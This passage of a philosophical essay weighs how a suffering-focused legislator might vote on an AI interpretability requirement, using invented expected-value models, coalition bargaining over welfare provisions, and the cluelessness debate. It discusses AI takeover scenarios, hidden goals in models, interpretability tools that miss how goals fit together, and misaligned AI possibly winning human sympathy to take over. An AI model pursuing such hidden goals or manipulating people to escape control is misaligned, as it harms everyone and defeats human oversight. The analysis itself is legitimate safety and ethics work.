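A requirement could increase the danger of near misses if it helped developers get an AI's goals almost right. This might happen with the Jacobian lens, which can list the concepts active in a model but can't show how the model connects them. Suppose a developer sees "minds", "happy" and "report" in the J-space of an AI that will run thousands of digital workers. The AI's goal may be for the minds to be happy and to report any problems, or for them to report that they are happy. The lens would list the same concepts for both goals, but the second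 would lead to a near miss.

A requirement could make near misses less likely if legislators set the standard high enough to expose the remaining errors, because the developer would have to explain how the model's concepts fit together. A weaker standard could make near misses more likely, since it might let a model with those errors pass and perhaps encourage the developer to give it more freedom.

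The requirement's effect also depends on where developers would be on Tomasik's curve without it. Companies want their AI systems to do what customers ask, so their own efforts may already bring AI to the most dangerous point on the curve. A requirement might then mostly help them get past it.

### Adding up the effects

A small model shows how these effects could combine. Here p and q are the probabilities of human control before and after the rule, whereas earlier they stood for the probability of an AI takeover. H is the value of human control, M is the value of a takeover, and d is how much the rule improves a human-controlled future, for example by leading people to treat digital minds better.

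Before the rule, the expected value is pH + (1 − p)M. Afterwards it is q(H + d) + (1 − q)M. Subtracting the first from the second gives the change:

(q − p)(H − M) + qd.

All the numbers below are invented. Let p be 0.80, q 0.85, H −1 and M −0.5, so the legislator expects both futures to be bad but human control to be worse. The rule's effect on who is in control is worth 0.05 × (−1 + 0.5) = −0.025, so she would vote against the rule if she considered nothing else.

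Suppose the rule also makes human control slightly better, with d at 0.05. That adds 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.0425, which brings the total to +0.0175. The improvement is only a tenth of the gap between H and M, but it applies to 85 futures in 100, while the change of control applies to just 5. The total is positive for any d above about 0.03.

Finally, suppose the rule moves 0.1 percentage points of probability from ordinary takeovers to near misses worth −50. This changes the total by 0.001 × (−50 + 0.5) = −0.0495, bringing it to −0.032. The shift affects only one future in a thousand, but it outweighs the benefit to all the futures under human control because a near miss is a hundred times as bad as an ordinary takeover.

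If a takeover would be worse than human control, with M at −2, the first step gives 0.05 × (−1 + 2) = +0.05. The legislator has the same opinion of humanity as before, but she now wants humans to stay in control, and on these numbers the near misses are no longer enough to make the rule harmful.

| Effects included | M = −0.5 | M = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in who is in control | −0.025 | +0.05 |
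| Also a better human-controlled future | +0.0175 | +0.0925 |
| Also more near misses | −0.032 | +0.0445 |

The side effects on human control could also be bad. If the rule mainly helped owners exploit digital minds, d might be −0.05. With no near misses, the total would then be −0.0675 if M is −0.5 and +0.0075 if M is −2.

Evidence supports only some of these inputs. In experiments with planted faults, researchers have found some hidden goals, which is a reason to expect q to be higher than p. But Barez and colleagues say it isn't clear that current methods are good enough to catch the crucial failures that behavioral tests miss. No evidence supports a gain of exactly 5 points. If false confidence or racing reduced q to 0.78 instead, the change in control would be worth +0.01 with M at −0.5 and −0.02 with M at −2.

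The figure of −1 for H only sets the scale, but its sign matters. Evidence about farms, wild animals and human happiness bears on the sign but doesn't settle it. The value of M relative to H is mostly a guess. Tomasik's invented figures for suffering would put M at about −0.92, which would make the change in control worth only −0.004. The side effects would then almost entirely determine the requirement's overall effect.

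The work on the J-space provides a little evidence about d, because it shows that safety tools can also produce evidence about welfare. But nobody has observed whether owners would treat digital minds better because of such evidence, so even the sign of d is uncertain. The inputs for near misses are pure guesses. With M at −0.5 and d at 0.05, moving 0.035 percentage points of probability to near misses, or about one future in 2,800, would cancel the rule's benefit.

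## What a pessimist should do about such requirements

The legislator still has to vote without knowing whether the bill's effect on the distant future would be good or bad. She can oppose it, abstain, support it, or support it while pressing for provisions against suffering. She also has to decide how much of her staff's time to spend on the bill.

### Opposing the bill

A pessimist has the best case for opposing the bill if she is fairly confident in her view. She might hold a lexical view, expect extreme suffering wherever humans settle, and think that a misaligned AI would leave a universe with few minds. Given those beliefs, the bill does harm, and voting against it is legal, peaceful and easy.

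Very little evidence supports the last of those beliefs. Tomasik's invented totals for the two futures differed by less than 10 percent, and a small adjustment reversed their order. Someone who opposes the bill on this basis would accept a higher risk of death for everyone alive because of a guess about what AI systems would build.

Pessimists who have written about extinction generally reject trying to make it more likely. DiGiovanni, who doubts that reducing extinction risk is good in expectation, gives several reasons:

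- It would damage efforts against suffering. If the public came to link those efforts with a wish for humanity to die, campaigners would lose influence over farms and digital minds. So the attempt would backfire even for someone who thought extinction would be good.
- Most people want humanity to continue, and altruists have good reasons to cooperate with people whose values differ from theirs.
- A disaster might leave survivors. They could fight over advanced technology and adopt harsher values, which their descendants could then carry into space.
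- The pessimist may be wrong about ethics, and common sense strongly condemns what she would be doing.

DiGiovanni directs these reasons at active and especially violent attempts. He thinks a person may defensibly decline to work on preventing extinction, much as most moral codes allow people to give less to charity than they could. Obstructing a safety rule falls between the two. The reasons apply much more strongly if the legislator organizes the repeal of a rule already in force, which raises the risk, than if she votes against a new bill, which leaves the risk where it was.

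Telling voters that she opposes the bill because human survival might be bad would harm the cause she cares about. Inventing another reason would deceive her colleagues and do more harm when they found out. Cooperation is almost as strong a reason to avoid obstruction as to avoid sabotage, since she would be taking away something other people value enormously for a benefit she can't be sure exists. The danger of survivors is a weaker reason here, because an AI takeover may leave nobody able to rebuild, though some takeovers would leave people alive.

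None of this is an argument for a badly written bill. If its test would certify dangerous models as safe, people have a reason to vote against it, whatever their view of the future.

But the interests of people alive now weigh heavily in favor of the bill. Suppose the bill cuts the chance of a takeover from 10 percent to 9 percent, and half of all takeovers would kill everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the bill would save 0.01 × 0.5 × 8 billion = 40 million lives in expectation. MacAskill (2025) notes in *Introducing Better Futures* that special obligations to people in the present generally favor work on survival. A legislator has more of these obligations than most people, since the 8 billion include her constituents.

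A pessimist could reply that animals alive now matter too, and that factory farming might end if humans died out. If she added up welfare over the next few decades, the animals might outweigh the people. But her duty to protect the people she represents doesn't depend on that sum, and she can help the animals through farm legislation without leaving anyone to die.

### Abstaining

One reason to abstain is honesty. A legislator who can't tell whether the bill will reduce or increase suffering may not want to endorse either claim. Abstaining also preserves her credibility for questions she understands better.

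But abstaining can affect the result, since it helps whichever side is ahead in a close vote. It also gives up any chance to improve the bill. Being unsure about the far future doesn't make her unsure about everything else, so the 40 million lives would still give her a reason to vote yes. Neutrality suits a small charity that studies s-risks better than it suits her, because the charity has no constituents and may know too little about testing AI models for its endorsement to mean much.

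### Supporting the bill without making it a priority

A pessimist can support the bill for the sake of people alive now, and because an AI takeover might be even worse than the human future she fears. But if her support is unconditional, she gets nothing in return. The final law might help owners control their digital workers more tightly without helping anyone find out whether they suffer.

Support also doesn't tell her how hard to work for the bill. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Philip Trammell, offers a simple model of that choice. It treats the expected value of the future as

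S × F,

where S is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and F is the expected value of the future if we avoid it, as a share of the best future we could feasibly reach.

Suppose S is 80 percent and F is 10 percent, which MacAskill says is close to his own view. The future is then worth 8 percent of the best feasible one. Removing every threat to survival would raise this to 10 percent, a gain of 2 points. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would raise it to 80 percent, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Just raising F to 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing all the risk. So work on the quality of the future may deserve money and people that now go to reducing threats to survival.

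Where to put the next dollar depends on more than the size of the possible gain. Forethought guesses that quality is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival but also 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on, so the two roughly cancel out. Quality is more neglected partly because people badly want to live. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million. By that measure, Americans would pay over $1 trillion for a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. There is no comparable demand for treating digital minds well, and people who profit from those minds may fight any law that protects them.

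This suggests that the legislator should put more of her effort into a clause about the welfare of the models. Many of her colleagues will want to work on an understanding requirement as the danger from AI becomes more obvious, but very few will volunteer to write the welfare clause.

#### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that F is positive and that failing to survive is worth about zero, but a pessimist can't safely assume either. MacAskill and Trammell concede that, from many perspectives, a misaligned AI takeover is very unlikely to be worth exactly zero. They therefore define failure to survive as a future whose value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where the best feasible future is 100. By that definition, a takeover that filled the galaxy with misery would count as survival with terrible quality.

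For a pessimist, raising S still does good only if a takeover would be worse than human control, but raising F does good either way. If she knows how to make the human future better, she can therefore be confident that doing so would help.

She should also ask which futures her work would save. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and an F of 19 percent, while a badly run one has a 38 percent risk and an F of 1 percent. The average F is 10 percent. But if she prevents a catastrophe, the chance that the world she saved is badly run is 0.38 ÷ (0.38 + 0.02) = 95 percent. The expected F of that world is therefore 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.9 percent.

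If badly run worlds instead have an F of −2 percent and the other numbers stay the same, the average future is still good, at 8.5 percent, but the expected F of a saved world is 0.95 × (−2) + 0.05 × 19 = −0.95 percent. So someone could be optimistic about the future in general and still doubt the value of the futures that a safety law would save. The effect may be weaker for an understanding requirement, because a country that can pass and enforce such a law is probably better run than most.

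Anthis thinks the value of the future must be highly positive before extinction risk becomes a priority. Anthis also argues that improving the quality of the future can gain more than preventing extinction, since it can gain the whole difference between the worst populated future and the best, while preventing extinction gains at most the difference between an empty future and a populated one.

Anthis responds to the objection that people have to survive before anyone can improve their lives. He argues that the reverse is also true, since keeping more people alive would add nothing if AI had already fixed the quality of their lives at zero. He also argues that a reform can matter without lasting. A peace treaty that collapses after a decade can still change history, unless it provokes an equal backlash. Similarly, companies might learn from a welfare clause how to look for distress in their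 models before a later government repeals it.

He expects the best work on survival to overlap, for now, with the best work on quality. If he is right, the legislator may be able to use the bill to work on both.

### Voting with several moral views in mind

So far the legislator has known how much weight she gives to suffering. If she isn't sure, she faces moral uncertainty, or uncertainty about what matters rather than what will happen. She could act on the view she finds most likely, but then a shift in her confidence from 49 to 51 percent would reverse her vote. A common alternative is to multiply the requirement's value under each view by her confidence in that view and add up the results.

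The two legislators agreed on every forecast, but one valued the bill at +9.9 and the other, who gave suffering 200 times the weight of happiness, valued it at −10. Someone who finds both views equally plausible would value it at 0.5 × 9.9 − 0.5 × 10 = −0.05, so she should very slightly prefer that the bill fail.

That calculation assumes that a unit of happiness matters equally on both views. She could just as well assume that a unit of suffering does. On the second view, happiness would then count for a 200th as much, and the bill would be worth 0.01 × (1,000 ÷ 200 − 10) = −0.05 instead of −10. The average becomes about +4.9, so the bill now looks clearly good, even though her forecasts and her confidence in each view haven't changed. She has no basis for choosing which unit to hold fixed.

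Lexical views, on which extreme suffering matters infinitely more than happiness, make the problem worse, because a 1 percent chance that such a view is correct could decide every vote. Few people accept this, just as few would let a slight suspicion that lying is always wrong settle every decision they make.

Moral uncertainty also affects optimists. DiGiovanni points out that it should make a committed pessimist more willing to prevent extinction, but someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally less eager to do so. Some plausible views give suffering more weight than happiness and others weigh the two equally, but hardly any give suffering less. Someone torn between these views should therefore lean at least slightly toward preventing suffering.

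### Supporting the bill with added provisions

Groups with different values can sometimes agree on a bill without agreeing on a common unit of value. Each group only has to judge, by its own standards, whether it would be better off with a deal.

Suppose one group cares mainly about preventing extinction and another mainly about preventing suffering. The second group offers to back the understanding requirement if the first will back two additions:

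- A welfare assessment of each new model, which looks for signs of distress in its behavior and its internal activity.
- Tests for conflict-prone behavior, such as making threats, carrying out a threat after it has stopped being useful, or giving up resources just to hurt a rival.

The numbers in this example are invented, and each group uses its own scale. The requirement is worth +10 to the extinction-focused group and −1 to the suffering-focused group. The provisions are worth −1 to the extinction-focused group, because they add delay and extra work, and +8 to the suffering-focused group.

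| | Chance of passing | Value to extinction-focused group | Value to suffering-focused group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bill, suffering-focused group opposed | 40% | +4 | −0.4 |
| Plain bill, suffering-focused group neutral | 50% | +5 | −0.5 |
| Bill with provisions, both groups in favor | 60% | +5.4 | +4.2 |

Both groups do best with the deal. The suffering-focused group gains more because the provisions directly address what it fears, whereas the requirement affects suffering only indirectly and could increase or reduce it. If this group threatened to oppose the plain bill to extract more, it would be using the kind of tactic that its own tests are meant to detect in AI systems, since it would gain only 0.1 from opposition while the other group would lose 1.

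#### Whether the bargain would last

Suppose new evidence convinces the suffering-focused group that the requirement does ten times as much harm as it thought, so that its value falls from −1 to −10. Keeping the deal is now worth 0.6 × (8 − 10) = −1.2. Breaking it and opposing the plain bill is worth 0.4 × (−10) = −4, because the bill would still have a 40% chance of passing. On these numbers, the group should keep the deal unless it values the requirement below −24.

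The bargain is more fragile for the extinction-focused group. If the provisions reduce the bill's value to that group by 2 instead of 1, the deal is worth 0.6 × (10 − 2) = +4.8, which is less than the +5 it would get from the plain bill with the other group neutral. The loss could easily be that large if welfare findings made people reluctant to restrict a dangerous model. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, mentions the possibility that advocacy for digital minds could help misaligned AI take over by winning human sympathy. The bill could reduce this danger by requiring the company to respond to a finding of distress by changing how it trains or uses the model, without loosening the security around it.

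Once the bill becomes law, the extinction-focused group could also be tempted to cheat by letting the provisions lapse, which would spare it a loss of 1. Cooperation gains it 0.4 per bill compared with the other group's neutrality, so it would need to expect at least three more such deals for keeping its word to be worthwhile. A bargain between groups that never expect to deal with each other again is therefore unstable. Having the same regulator run the safety and welfare tests on the same evidence would help, because nobody could quietly drop one without disrupting the other.

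The strongest argument against adding provisions is that they could keep the bill from passing or become paperwork that changes nothing. If they lowered the bill's chance of passing from 50 to 45 percent, the first group would have no reason to accept them. If companies could satisfy the welfare test by asking a model whether it was happy, the second group would get nothing in return for its support, and the public might wrongly conclude that the models were fine.

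Even so, this response fits the pessimist's position best, because she doesn't have to know whether human survival is good to want humans to behave better if they survive. She should spend most of her effort on the provisions. If the amendment fails, the interests of people alive now are still a reason to vote for the bill without it, provided its safety test is sound.

### Whether anyone can estimate these effects

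This advice assumes that people can at least make rough estimates of what the bill and its provisions would do. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that they can't, if the aim is to do what is best for everyone across the whole future. His argument has three premises:

1. To prefer one action on those grounds, we need reason to expect that an ideal version of ourselves, who could add up every consequence, would rate it higher.
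2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no reason to expect that the ideal version would rate one action higher than the other, or rate them equally.
3. Our understanding is that coarse, partly because many important possibilities have never occurred to us. He calls this problem unawareness.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any action to another for the sake of the total good.

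DiGiovanni uses imprecise probabilities to make this more exact. A person keeps every set of probabilities that her evidence allows, instead of choosing one probability for each outcome. For example, if misaligned AI takes over, it might fill space with paperclips or leave humans 1 percent of the reachable universe. One set might give the paperclip outcome an 80 percent chance and another only 20 percent. One action is better than another only if it has a higher expected value on every set. If each action has the higher expected value on some sets, the two are incomparable.

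He applies this to research on AI control, which tries to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. In one of his cases, the research lowers the chance of a future run by rogue AI by 2 percentage points and raises the chance of one run by benevolent humans by 1 point. He scores the rogue AI future at 0.7. The research has a value of +0.0058 if the benevolent human future scores 2.0, but −0.0122 if it scores only 0.2. He acknowledges making up the numbers but argues that nobody has grounds for choosing much narrower ranges.

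An understanding requirement has the same weaknesses. The legislator would have to know that human control is better than a takeover, which DiGiovanni calls outcome robustness. For what he calls implementation robustness, she would also have to know that the rule lowers the chance of a takeover without causing something equally bad, such as complacency at AI companies or a war.

#### Replies to the argument

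Some critics think the consequences we haven't thought of should cancel out, since we don't know whether they are good or bad. DiGiovanni answers that each new discovery upsets the balance. Someone who learns that kindness toward digital minds might help a rogue AI should also change her guess about what else she has missed, and it is unclear in which direction or by how much. This shows that exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but not that the remaining imbalance must be too large to estimate.

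Others object that the argument would also prevent people from making ordinary decisions, which always involve things they haven't considered. DiGiovanni replies that in everyday life we understand the main causes and have a record of success, whereas people trying to improve the far future have repeatedly found new considerations that reversed their conclusions. The debate about extinction is an example, since thinking about farm animals, digital minds or near misses can change the answer.

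*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* distinguishes a hard question from one that nobody could reasonably judge, however carefully they investigated. It calls the claim that a question is of the second kind extremely strong, and says it is "wildly premature to close the door on further inquiry." This is a good reason not to treat cluelessness as settled, but it doesn't give the legislator an estimate to use today.

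A more technical objection is that someone who can't compare some of her options can trade her way to a worse result. Suppose the legislator can't compare a strong bill with no bill, or no bill with a slightly weaker version of the strong one. She might let colleagues drop the strong bill and then accept the weaker version, even though she considers it worse than the strong one. DiGiovanni replies that this assumes she must ignore her earlier choices. If she remembers that she gave up the strong bill, she can refuse the weaker one.

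#### What cluelessness would change

If DiGiovanni is right, effects on the far future give pessimists no reason to oppose the bill and optimists no reason to support it. Those effects also give no reason to support the added provisions, since nobody could say whether welfare assessments would do more good than harm in the long run.

The legislator couldn't break the tie by adding the 40 million lives to the same calculation either. If the bill's long-term value could be anywhere from −1,000 to +1,000 and the lives are worth +1, the range becomes −999 to +1,001, and she still can't tell whether the bill is good.

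She would need a reason to judge the lives separately. One approach, called bracketing, is to set aside the consequences she has no clue about and compare the rest. DiGiovanni thinks people who accept it should arguably favor causes with nearer-term benefits. Alternatively, she could rely on values that never depended on the total good. He stresses that cluelessness doesn't affect these values, such as honesty and compassion. A duty to protect her constituents would favor the bill if its safety test was sound, and compassion toward models that may already be able to suffer would favor the welfare assessment.
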